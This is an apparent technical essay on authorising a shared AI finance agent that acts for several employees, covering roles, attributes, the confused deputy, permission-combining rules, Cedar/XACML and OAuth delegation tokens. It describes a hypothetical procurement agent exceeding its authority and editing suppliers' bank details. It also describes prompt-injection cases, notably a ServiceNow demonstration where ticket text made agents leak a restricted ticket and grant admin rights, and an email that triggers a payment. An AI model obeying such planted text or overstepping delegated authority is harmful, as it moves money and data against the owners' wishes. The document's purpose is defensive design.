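P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls would allow to happen, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. An implementation meets the requirement if the policy permits every effect it allows, even if it also blocks some useful work. If the payments service accepts a general credential for "payments", the finance channel fails the requirement unless every payment passes through a gateway that checks the amount and the account.

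A limit on each call also does not limit the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and hands the task to two purchasing agents. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two. In the finance channel, someone could avoid needing a second approver by splitting the roofing bill into two payments of 7,000 euros. To prevent this, φ has to depend on earlier payments as well as the current arguments, for example on the total the company has already paid that supplier for the same invoice.

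### Requesting, approving and executing

The rule "Alice may not release payments" doesn't specify whether she may request a release. Chen and colleagues record distinctions like this in each principal's "authority signature", which lists the operations and binding decisions open to the principal, the resources they apply to and any approvals they depend on. In their banking example, a Case Handler with full authority can pay a client's compensation directly. In a stricter bank, the Case Handler can only request the payment and a Payment Reviewer can only approve it, so neither can pay the client alone.

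For release_payment, the signature separates three rights. Requesting puts a drafted payment in front of the approvers. Approving gives binding consent, and executing sends the payment to the bank. With these rights and the limits on arguments, the three roles of the finance channel look like this:

| Role | Operation | Right | Resources and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read_ledger | request | The company ledger |
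| Clerk | draft_payment | request | Registered suppliers; account number must match the register |
| Clerk | release_payment | request | Any complete draft |
| Approver | read_ledger, read_payroll | request | The company ledger; salary records |
| Approver | release_payment | request, approve | One approver up to 10,000 euros; above that, two approvers who did not draft the payment |
| Engineer | read_logs | request | Server logs without salary data |
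| Engineer | restart_service | request | Services on the engineers' restart list |

Only the gateway may execute the six operations. Only release_payment needs an approval, so the gateway runs all other requests at once if they meet the limits. Alice still lacks permission to release a payment, but the gateway can now treat her message about the roofing firm as a request to draft a payment of 14,000 euros, followed by a request to release it, which Bob and Dana can approve or ignore. Without the split, the gateway would have to reject the second half of a clerk's ordinary instruction or treat her as an approver.

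Signatures also make it possible to work out who could bring about an outcome. Chen and colleagues look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals who can achieve the outcome together but could not do so if any member dropped out. Counting only the people, the coalitions for a new payment are:

| Situation | 9,000 euros | 14,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at work | {Alice, Bob} or {Alice, Dana} | {Alice, Bob, Dana} |
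| Alice away, Dana also acting as clerk | {Dana} | none |

The bottom row shows a gap in the company's rules. The ban on approving one's own draft applies only above 10,000 euros, so Dana can draft and release 9,000 euros alone while Alice is on holiday. Chen and colleagues rate a configuration by the smallest coalition that is sufficient in at least one state it allows. By that measure, the channel's rating for a 9,000-euro payment is one person all year round, even if the holiday lasts only a week. The company could close the gap by extending the ban to all payments.

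Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials, and determined which coalitions could achieve each one. The names of the settings were a poor guide to what they allowed. Codex's Full Access mode made all 599 outcomes possible, compared with 597 in the mode that asks the user for approval, but the share the agent could achieve alone rose from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool but still lets it run shell commands, which could produce the same 537 outcomes as the less restricted Build mode.

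The limits on release_payment, like the separate release program on Linux, work only if the agent has no other route to the payments service. A designer therefore has to check every operation that can lead to a restricted outcome, including those with harmless-sounding names, such as a general tool for sending web requests.

The method counts principals but does not measure how carefully they judge. In Gemini CLI's default mode, adding a language-model reviewer raised the average number of principals per outcome from 1.857 to 2.837. However, the reviewer might accept the same false invoice as the agent, and would then add little protection.

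### The agent's own identity and role

Companies often avoid these questions by giving the agent a person's login or an existing service account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that drew on comments on the concept paper, warns against sharing credentials and running agents under local user accounts. If the agent uses Alice's login, the records attribute its actions to her, and neither she nor the company can prove whether she or the agent acted. NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which such agents often carry as credentials.

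NIST's advice fits a personal assistant more easily than a shared agent. The finance agent has four users, so binding it to one of them would misattribute requests from the other three. The company can instead bind the agent's identity to itself as operator, name an employee responsible for the agent, and identify the requester from the message stamp on each call. Booth and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task and how to tie that identity to the people who approve the agent's actions.

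Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose developers, in a hurry, reuse a service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed delegated authority and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Nobody is clearly responsible for the agent, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs. The bank details matter most for the finance channel, because the check against the supplier register is useless if the agent can edit the register.

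An agent with its own identity does not necessarily need a role. A good argument against giving it one is that an agent with no authority of its own can misuse only the authority of the requester. But without a role, the company cannot give the agent fewer permissions than its users have. Bob may be entitled to close the company's bank accounts through the bank's website, but the company may not want an agent to do that for him. Scheduled work is also difficult without a role, because if the agent posts a list of overdue invoices every Monday, there is no requester whose authority it can use.

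The finance agent should therefore have a small role that mainly limits what it can do. The role lets the agent pass on requests for the six operations if each call carries the stamp of an authenticated message. It also lets the agent read the ledger on Mondays without a requester. It does not let the agent approve anything, because if an administrator added the agent to the approver role, the gateway could count Bob and the agent as the two approvers for 14,000 euros.

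Within that ceiling, the agent can often do a task in several ways. To check whether the company has already paid the roofing firm, it could read that supplier's ledger entries or send the whole ledger to an outside analysis service. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs, should guide this choice too. The agent should look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) are all among the permissions G it already has (A(π) ⊆ G). If it finds none, it can ask for a specific addition to G. An administrator who looked only at the plan to export the ledger might conclude that the task needed that much access.

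Sub-agents raise the question of whether an extra participant adds a safeguard or just another holder of the same power. Chen and colleagues call these authority separation and authority replication, and tell them apart with a score for each principal p:

- a(p) = (1/|X|) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the outcomes x in X.

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p, and outcomes that p cannot help to achieve add nothing. In Codex's approval mode, the main agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, which gives (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. Each sub-agent it started held the same authority and also scored 0.764, and the main agent's score did not fall. In Gemini CLI's default mode, the main agent scored 0.527 and a sub-agent for investigating code scored only 0.115, which shows that developers can limit agents' authority better than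 Codex's approval mode does.

The finance agent's invoice checker should have access only to read_ledger. If it inherits all the main agent's permissions, it may reassure the approvers while giving a malicious invoice a second route to the payments tools.

### When roles multiply

Three roles are enough for the finance channel, but suppose the company grows to four countries with six departments in each, and sets three spending limits for approvers. Giving every combination its own role would require 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 approver roles, a problem known as role explosion. An early sign is a role name that contains data, such as "approver-Spain-maintenance-10000". Administrators who cannot find the right role among dozens tend to assign a broad one, and NIST names broad role-based entitlements as a persistent problem that agents are likely to make worse.

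Attribute-based access control replaces the 72 roles with one rule about the properties of people and resources. For an approver u and a payment p, the rule could be:

- country(p) ∈ countries(u), department(p) ∈ departments(u), and amount(p) ≤ limit(u).

If Dana starts covering a second department, an administrator adds it to her record without changing the rule. One standard of this type is Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, objects, attributes and policies in a single graph. Booth and colleagues are considering it for NIST's project and think it suits agents because it supports delegation and can update policies when events occur.

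Some rules depend on a person's connection to one particular item, such as whether Dana drafted payment 731, which her job title and other attributes don't show. Relationship-based access control stores these connections as links, such as "Dana drafted payment 731" or "payment 731 belongs to the roof project", and follows them to grant or refuse access. The finance channel can combine all three approaches. Dana's role makes her an approver, the payment's amount determines how many approvers it needs, and the drafting link disqualifies her if she drafted it.

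An administrator can read a role's permissions from a list, but has to test a rule based on attributes or relationships against every pending payment to find out what Dana may approve today. Anyone who can edit an attribute can also change access. If Alice fills in the department on each draft, she can choose which approvers see it, and a drafter who wanted to get a doubtful payment through would pick the least attentive ones. The department should come from the purchase order or another record that the drafter cannot edit.

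### Authority by area, not seniority

A simpler scheme, in which everyone has a rank and the agent follows the most senior person, cannot represent even the small table that the finance channel started with. Suppose each person u has a rank r(u), each operation o has a threshold t(o), and u may perform o whenever r(u) ≥ t(o). Then a person can do everything that anyone of equal or lower rank can. The company deliberately lets Alice draft payments but not release them, and Bob release them but not draft them, so no choice of ranks and thresholds can reproduce the table.

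Relying on rank also makes impersonation more rewarding. Fraudsters already pose as chief executives and order urgent payments, because employees hesitate to question them. An agent that deferred to seniority would have the same weakness, and a real executive could cause similar trouble by asking for something outside their job. A defined area of authority avoids both problems by specifying which operations a person may request or approve, on which resources and up to what limit. If the chief executive joins the finance channel and asks for the payroll file, the gateway should refuse until the head of finance, who owns the file, grants access.

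## Deciding whose permissions apply when the agent acts for several people

The gateway can look up who sent each message and what that person's role allows. It also needs a rule for actions that more than one person has shaped, such as paying the roofing invoice. The agent's effective authority is the set of permissions it may use for a given action after the gateway combines everyone's permissions. Getting this set wrong causes a fault that programmers knew about long before language models.

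### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and the operating system let the compiler write to any file in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

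The compiler had authority from two sources, the person who ran it and its own licence for the directory, and it could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets. The user would give the compiler a ticket that identified one output file and authorised writing to it. The compiler would use a separate ticket for its statistics, so it could not mix up the two.

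A confused deputy is a program that one party causes to misuse authority another party gave it. The finance agent becomes one if Alice asks for salary figures she isn't allowed to see and the agent fetches them using its own access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same example, in which a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. This definition is too broad to use as a design rule. The release program reads the bank key at Bob's request, though Bob has no right to read the key. This meets all four conditions, but the company built the program to do it. The difference is that the key's owner decided that approvers could cause this use of it,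 whereas nobody at Tymshare decided that users could overwrite the billing file.

Agents make the fault harder to find. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, and authority passes through a chain of people, sub-agents and services. A hostile request can also arrive inside a document or email. A programmer could have found the compiler's flaw by reading its code, but an agent that refuses Alice's request for salaries today may agree to a differently worded one tomorrow.

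### A notation for who is asking

To avoid the fault, the gateway has to record both the agent and the person it is acting for. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out a notation for this. Its typical case is a workstation that requests files from a server on behalf of the logged-in user, but the notation works equally well for an agent.

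- **A says s**: principal A makes the statement s, which can be a request.
- **A controls s**: the system trusts A on s, so it acts on s if A says it. An access control list for s names the principals who control s.
- **A ⇒ B**, "A speaks for B": if A says something, the system may treat B as having said it too. Group membership takes this form, as in Bob ⇒ approvers.
- **A ∧ B**: A and B jointly. A ∧ B says s exactly when A says s and B says s.
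- **B|A**, "B quoting A": B says that A says s.
- **A as R**: A acting in role R, usually with reduced powers.
- **B for A**: B acting on A's behalf, after A has delegated to B.

A quotation is weak evidence of what the quoted person said. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues point out in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1991) that when B quotes A, B could be mistaken or lying. A call that the language model attributes to Alice is only a quotation until the gateway finds supporting evidence from Alice.

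"B for A" adds support for agent B's claim to be acting for user A. Abadi and colleagues define it as (B ∧ D)|A, where D is an imaginary delegation server. When Alice delegates to the agent, she declares that D will back whatever the agent attributes to her. Nobody has to build D, and Abadi and colleagues note that nobody can attack an imaginary server.

The calculus also lets a delegate act without a separate delegation if the person makes the same statement herself. In a chat channel, the gateway has Alice's message on record, but the agent's call differs from it. Alice wrote that the roofing invoice was due and asked the agent to pay it, while the call contains a bank account number that she never typed. The agent needs a delegation to cover the difference, so the company has to decide how far that delegation extends.

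Joint requests are also stricter than a conversation might suggest. For Alice ∧ Bob to make a request, both must make the same one. "Please pay this" and "it should go out today" do not qualify. The agent cannot get around this by claiming to act for both, because of a law of the calculus:

- agent for (Alice ∧ Bob) = (agent for Alice) ∧ (agent for Bob).

To make a joint request, the agent therefore needs a valid request from Alice and another from Bob. Because Alice ∧ Bob speaks for Alice and also speaks for Bob, a valid joint request passes any access list that either of them would pass alone, as well as lists that require both.

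In the calculus, joining a principal to itself changes nothing, so a rule meant to require two approvers can't be written as "approvers ∧ approvers". That is the same as "approvers", and Bob would satisfy it alone. Abadi and colleagues suggest adding variables, so that an entry could read x ∧ y, where x and y are both approvers and x ≠ y.

### Why "the agent for Alice" needs its own entry

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of the calculus is valid, and even a fairly general version of the access question takes exponential time. Abadi and colleagues therefore restricted the form of requests and access lists so that a simple matching procedure could decide access. A request of the form "B for A" matches an entry of the same form if B speaks for the entry's delegate and A speaks for the entry's delegator. Requests and entries with different numbers of links do not match.

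For draft_payment, this gives the following results:

| Entry on the access list | Alice, acting directly | The agent, acting as itself | The agent for Alice | The agent for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clerks | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| agent | refused | allowed | refused | refused |
| agent for clerks | refused | refused | allowed | refused |

If a company puts only the agent's own account on the access list, a request from Carol succeeds because it looks like the agent's own. An "agent for clerks" entry prevents this by allowing calls only when the agent is acting for a clerk.

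Alice and "the agent for Alice" are also different principals, so they can have different permissions. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses requests from a workstation known to be malicious, even if an honest user has logged in there. Conversely, a server may let a trusted machine read a program that the user may only run, because the machine is expected to run the program without showing it to the user. In the finance channel, the head of finance could let clerks delete drafts by hand but not through the agent. Clerks could also be allowed to create drafts only through the agent, because the gateway checks the account number against the supplier register.

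Roles help when one person has two jobs. While Dana covers for Alice, the agent can work as "agent for (Dana as clerk)". This principal is weaker than "agent for Dana" and does not match an access list entry for "agent for approvers", even though Dana is an approver. The agent also cannot recover Dana's full powers on its own. If it follows an instruction in an invoice to release the payment, the access list blocks the call.

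In the companion paper, Lampson and colleagues let any principal name others who may speak for it, so if A says that B speaks for A, the system accepts it. They warn that this rule is too powerful when A is a group. Bob speaks for the approvers, so he could make the agent an approver just by saying so. The company should accept changes to a group only from whoever manages the directory.

### Five rules for combining permissions

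The notation identifies who is behind a call, but there are five common ways to decide what the agent may do when several people are involved. Let P(x) be the permissions of person x, C the permissions available to the agent's account, r the requester, and S the set of people whose instructions shaped the action. The table uses the six permissions from the finance channel's original table.

| Rule | Effective authority | Alice and Bob | All four people |
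|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own permissions | C | all six | all six |
| Requester's permissions | P(r) | Alice's two for her requests, Bob's three for his | each person's own, for that person's requests |
| Union | every permission that anyone in S has | read_ledger, draft_payment, read_payroll, release_payment | all six |
| Intersection | only permissions that everyone in S has | read_ledger | none |
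| Consent of each resource owner | whatever the owners have agreed to | set by the head of finance | set by the heads of finance and engineering |

**The agent's own permissions** are the easiest to set up, since the company only needs to manage one account. Using them is safe only if everyone who can reach the agent is allowed to do everything it can do, as with an agent that only searches public documentation. In the finance channel, this would make the agent a confused deputy by design.

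**Using the requester's permissions** works well when each call has one requester. OAuth, a widely used standard, follows this pattern. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that OAuth was designed to let software act for one human with a subset of that person's permissions. The rule fails if the system misidentifies the requester. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer puts an agent in a chat channel to answer questions. The agent runs with the officer's permissions whoever is asking, so a junior employee could learn salaries from it.

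**The union** gives the agent powers that no single employee has. With Alice and Bob in the conversation, it could both draft and release a payment of 9,000 euros. Each new participant can only add permissions, so someone who wanted the agent to do more would only have to bring in a colleague with more permissions.

**The intersection** has the opposite problem, because each new participant can only remove permissions. As with the restricted token on Windows, Alice and Bob share only read_ledger. If Carol helps shape the request, the agent cannot even read the ledger, because she shares no permissions with the others. With the finer rights from the previous section, Alice and Bob would also share the right to request a release, but a request alone does not send money. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 Cloudflare paper, Silverlock calls the shared set a "conservative common grant" and accepts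 that it makes a shared agent much less useful.

The intersection of everyone's permissions suits answers better than actions. If the agent posts ledger figures in the channel, everyone there can read them, so it makes sense to consider everyone's permissions. But when Bob asks the agent to release a payment, Carol's presence shouldn't matter. A later section covers what the agent may tell the people present.

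**Requiring each resource owner's consent** allows policies that the other rules cannot express. The head of finance could let the agent draft payments when a clerk asks and release them when an approver asks, whoever else has joined the conversation. The gateway allows a call if and only if the owner of every resource it touches has agreed to that use on behalf of the people the agent is acting for. A report on whether server failures delayed any payments would need consent from the heads of both engineering and finance, because it uses the logs and the ledger. Writing these policies takes work, and an owner who hasn't considered a case may refuse too much or agree to something too broad. An owner's consent also doesn't show that anyone asked for the action.

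### Limiting the agent to the task

The most useful rule for the finance channel starts with the requester's permissions and narrows them. In Silverlock's design, the system begins each task by intersecting three sets of permissions: those of the person who started the task, those of the agent service and those in an approved template for that kind of task. It then applies the rules of the resource owners and the organisation. In symbols:

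- E = P(r) ∩ C ∩ T ∩ O

T is the set of permissions that the task needs, and O is the set that the owners and the company allow. This intersection combines several limits on one person's request, not the permissions of several people. To test the formula, suppose that C and O each contain all six permissions.

| Request | P(r) | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: pay the roofing invoice | read_ledger, draft_payment | read_ledger, draft_payment, release_payment | read_ledger, draft_payment |
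| Bob: release payment 740, for 9,000 euros | read_ledger, read_payroll, release_payment | read_ledger, release_payment | read_ledger, release_payment |
| Carol: list everyone's salary | read_logs, restart_service | read_payroll | none |
| No person: post the overdue invoices on Monday | read_ledger | read_ledger | read_ledger |

In Alice's task, the agent can prepare the payment but must ask an approver to release it. In Bob's task, the agent loses access to payroll, although Bob has it. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to attach the salary list, the gateway will refuse the call.

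P(r) and C should stay separate even when the agent is its own requester, as in the Monday job. C is the ceiling on what the agent may pass on for other people. If the company treated it as the agent's own authority, only the task limit would prevent that job from accessing payroll.

The formula has room for only one requester, which is a problem for the roofing invoice. Silverlock fixes the authority when a task starts and lets it shrink but never grow. An action that needs more authority has to begin as a new task. Applied to the finance channel, this means that Bob's remark cannot add his permissions to Alice's task. The agent drafts the payment under Alice's authority, and the gateway gives the draft a number, say 740. If Bob wants to release it, he starts a separate task under his own authority. (At 14,000 euros, the release would need Dana's approval as well.)

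The gateway should pass only the payment's number and its checked details from one task to the other. Otherwise, text from Alice's conversation could influence the agent while it has Bob's permissions. The words "it should go out today" should not start the release either. Instead, the gateway can show Bob the supplier, account and amount, and ask him to confirm. His confirmation then identifies one payment and authorises its release in the same step, like Hardy's ticket for one output file.

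Separate tasks make the agent more awkward to use, because it cannot draw freely on what it learned from Alice when it helps Bob, and people may have to repeat themselves. Silverlock presents separation and the common grant as the two options for a shared agent today, and describes end-to-end access control for several users as an open problem.

Someone also has to decide what permissions each task needs. In Silverlock's design, a person or a trusted system writes a template once for each kind of task, so the number of templates does not grow with the number of requests. An unusual but legitimate task may fail because no template covers it. Zhou and Zhang describe more automatic methods. MiniScope selects permissions to cover a plan that the agent has proposed, and Conseca derives rules from context that someone has designated as trusted. These methods save work, but if a language model chooses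 the limits after reading the roofing firm's email, the person who wrote the email can influence those limits.

### When one person's text uses another person's authority

A demonstration on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, shows why the task limit matters. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, set up several of the platform's AI agents so that only an administrator could use them. He also created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's.

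That user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and enlisted a more capable agent. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket. The platform's access lists had stopped the user from opening the restricted ticket directly, and its protection against this type of attack was on. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents out.

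The attack worked because the agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. Costello tested his own configuration, so the report does not show how often attackers do this, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. However, ServiceNow confirmed that the underlying behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation.

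Intersecting the requester's permissions with the agents' would not have stopped the attack, because the administrator and the agents were all allowed to read both tickets. A task limit would have stopped it if the task had been "read this ticket and set its category", since that doesn't include reading a different ticket and copying its text. The attacker could still have tricked the agent into choosing the wrong category. AppOmni recommends having a person review the actions of powerful tools, and putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless agent cannot enlist a powerful one.

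*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar path that ends in a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. The tool can verify which agent called it, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call. The formula works only if T accompanies every call, including calls by sub-agents, and whether it does depends on how the company records delegation.

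### When two authorised people disagree

Sometimes everyone has the necessary permission but they want different things. Suppose Bob asks the agent to release the 9,000-euro payment, and Dana asks it to wait until someone has inspected the roof. Either approver may release a payment of that size, so the formula can't determine whose request the agent should follow.

**Priority by area of authority** works when the people are responsible for different things. If Carol wants to restart the payments service at noon and Bob wants to use it then, the company can let Carol decide because the service is in her area. This method does not settle conflicts between Bob and Dana, who have the same role, unless the company divides their work further, for example by making Dana responsible for building maintenance.

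**Letting a denial override a permission** would put the payment on hold. This is a sensible default for payments because the company can send a delayed payment later but may never recover one it has sent. For some other operations, waiting is more dangerous. If a faulty service is exposing customers' data and Carol wants to restart it, another engineer's objection should not automatically stop her. The company therefore needs to choose a default for each operation and limit who can block it. For payments, only someone who could have approved the release should be able to hold it. Otherwise, a single message from Carol could stop the company paying its suppliers.

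**Referral to a person** is the best way to settle any remaining disagreement. The gateway can keep the payment on hold and ask the head of finance, who owns the resource, to decide. This takes time, and Silverlock warns that people who receive too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. For the finance channel, I would combine the last two rules, so that an approver's objection holds the payment and the head of finance decides only if another approver still wants to release it.

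The rule "the latest message wins" works when one person corrects herself, but applying it to Bob and Dana would only encourage them to keep repeating themselves. The gateway also needs a reliable way to detect Dana's objections, since she may write something as vague as "hmm, not sure about the roof one". The gateway can let the language model place a hold based on such a remark, because a mistaken hold does little harm. Only an explicit action by Dana or the head of finance should lift the hold.

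When users give conflicting instructions, the language model should not decide which user takes priority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on instructions from several users, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. The models had to choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. Conflict between users made nearly all of them less accurate. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, which had the best overall score, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. Newer models may do better, but a company can avoid these errors by using ordinary code to apply the priority rule.

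Yang and colleagues used a fixed hierarchy because it gave each test a clear correct answer. They do not recommend one for real workplaces. They think that authority there should come from ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### How Cedar and XACML represent several people

A company can write its rules in a policy language and have the gateway call a separate program for each decision. Some policy languages make it easier than others to represent an agent that acts for someone else.

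In Cedar, a request has exactly one principal, one action, one resource and a context, which is a record of further facts. There is no built-in way to write "the agent for Alice". One solution is to make Alice the principal and put the agent in the context:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"clerk",
    action == Action::"draft_payment",
    resource
)
when { context.agent == Agent::"finance-agent" };
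```

Another option is for the gateway to query Cedar twice, once with Alice as the principal and once with the agent, and to run the call only if both answers are "Allow". This computes P(r) ∩ C and keeps the policies simple, but it cannot express a rule about the combination of Alice and the agent. For example, if the agent may delete drafts for other people, the policies cannot let Alice delete drafts by hand but not through the agent. In either case, Cedar relies on the gateway to supply the correct names.

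Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides every "permit". Dana's hold is therefore easy to express if the gateway records it on the payment:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"release_payment",
    resource
)
when { resource.on_hold };
```

The "forbid" policy does not block a payment whose record has no on_hold field. The missing field causes an error, and Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, so another policy may permit the release. Cedar does this so that one faulty policy cannot make an application refuse every request. It reports the error along with its decision, so the gateway should refuse to release a payment whenever Cedar reports an error.

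XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, allows several subjects in one request. Its specification gives the example of a high-value financial transaction that more than one person must approve. Version 3.0 has separate categories for the subject that started the request, any intermediary that passed it on and the recipient of the results, if that is someone else. One request can therefore include Alice, the finance agent and a colleague who will see the answer. The company can define its own categories, such as "first approver" and "second approver", and write a rule that the two approvers must be different people.

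XACML also lets the policy writer choose how to combine the results of several policies. Under "permit-overrides", one permission is enough, so if each person has a policy, the result is the union of their permissions. Under "deny-overrides", any denial refuses the request, which gives the intersection only if each policy explicitly denies whatever its person may not do. A policy that doesn't apply to a request does not count as a denial, so somebody else's permission would then decide the result. "First-applicable" uses the first policy in the list that applies, which suits priority by area of authority.

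XACML 3.0 also has an option called "only-one-applicable", which returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies. A gateway could respond to that result by referring the matter to a person, for example when the heads of finance and engineering have both written policies for the same server. OASIS removed this option from its 2024 draft of version 4.0, though policy writers may still define their own combining rules.

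## Recording, limiting and revoking delegated authority

The gateway now has a rule for what the agent may do for Alice or for Bob, but it also needs evidence that they gave the agent this authority. This evidence is usually a token, a small piece of data that a trusted server issues and other services check. A good token shows whom the agent is acting for, what it may do and when its permission ends. The common token formats record this well for one person but have no place to record a second person.

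### Impersonation and delegation

When the agent drafts payment 740 for Alice, the company's log could record the action in either of these ways:

```
14:02   U-1007 (Alice)                      draft_payment 740
14:02   finance-agent for U-1007 (Alice)    draft_payment 740
```

The top line is the result of impersonation. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, uses this term when one party receives another's rights and services cannot tell the two apart. The bottom line is the result of delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it represents Alice.

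*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, compares impersonation to giving a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut your friend out without changing your code. The draft therefore requires a delegation to be attributable to its recipient and revocable separately from any other, and an agent that logs in with Alice's password meets neither requirement.

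Jones and colleagues note that a server can limit impersonation to certain rights, a short period or a single use. A company may have to use impersonation if an old payments system only recognises employees' accounts. In that case, the gateway should record the agent's name in its own log.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says each audit log entry must include the agent's identifier, the person it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and a number that links related requests. The log must also record any revocation and its cause. Bucci and colleagues would add who delegated what to whom. If an employee adds a colleague to a file's access list at someone else's request, an ordinary log shows who made the change but not who requested it.

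### A token for the agent acting for Alice

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular job. An authorisation server, which issues the company's tokens, handles the trade. For the roofing invoice, it could work like this:

1. Alice signs in and allows the agent to act for her. The agent program receives a token that represents her.
2. When Alice's message M-482 arrives, the program sends her token to the authorisation server as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scopes, which are the permissions it is asking for.
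3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. Alice's token can contain a "may_act" field that names the finance agent as a party allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token that names both of them.

If the program leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation. With it, the new token could contain:

```
{
  "iss":     "https://login.company.example",
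  "aud":     "https://gateway.company.example",
  "exp":     1796126700,
  "sub":     "U-1007",
  "scope":   "read_ledger draft_payment",
  "act":     { "sub": "finance-agent" },
  "request": "M-482"
}
```

The "sub" field identifies Alice as the subject, and "act" identifies the agent as the current actor. The other standard fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time and the scopes. The "request" field, added for the finance channel, records which message the agent was working on. Without it, the token would show only that Alice had authorised the agent at some point. The scopes omit release_payment because Alice cannot delegate a permission she does not have.

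A scope such as "draft_payment" is too coarse to specify the supplier's account number or the amount, so the gateway still has to check those. When a service passes a request along a chain of internal programs, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a further exchange, in which the service trades the access token for a transaction token. This token can include details such as the amount, and it works only for a payment that matches them, so a token stolen from a log cannot be used to send a larger sum.

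A program should also request access to few services at a time. Jones and colleagues explain that a request naming several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If the agent requests read_ledger and draft_payment for both the ledger and the payments service, it asks for four combinations of scope and service when it needs two.

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who gets a copy. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties a token to a private key, which the program uses to sign a fresh proof for each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) lists DPoP among the building blocks for delegation and covers key binding for both the current actor and earlier ones. DPoP proves that the caller holds the key, but not that Alice asked for the call. Kasselman and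 colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, since a malicious document could cause it to reveal them.

### A token for the sub-agent

To check whether the company has already paid the roofing firm, the finance agent calls its invoice checker. It performs another exchange, with its current token as the subject token and the checker's as the actor token:

```
{
  "iss":     "https://login.company.example",
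  "aud":     "https://gateway.company.example",
  "exp":     1796126400,
  "sub":     "U-1007",
  "scope":   "read_ledger",
  "act":     { "sub": "invoice-checker",
               "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" } },
  "request": "M-482"
}
```

Alice is still the subject. The outer "act" identifies the checker as the current actor, and the inner "act" identifies the finance agent as the previous one. The new token expires earlier and has only one scope, but the standard does not require the server to narrow it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, and leave the details to each company's policy.

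The standard forbids the gateway from using the inner "act" in its rules. A service must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company wants the checker to read the ledger only when the finance agent started it. The authorisation server can enforce this by refusing to issue the checker a token when any other program asks for one. It could also put the result in a top-level field, such as "task": "check-invoice", which the gateway may consider.

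A service that reads the list of earlier actors depends on the latest token issuer to have copied it faithfully, as *OAuth Actor Receipts* points out. That draft proposes separately signed evidence for earlier steps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for preserving and checking the delegation path, some of which disclose only part of it. Until a company adopts a safeguard like these, the list is useful for an investigation but weak as proof.

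### When both Alice and Bob delegate

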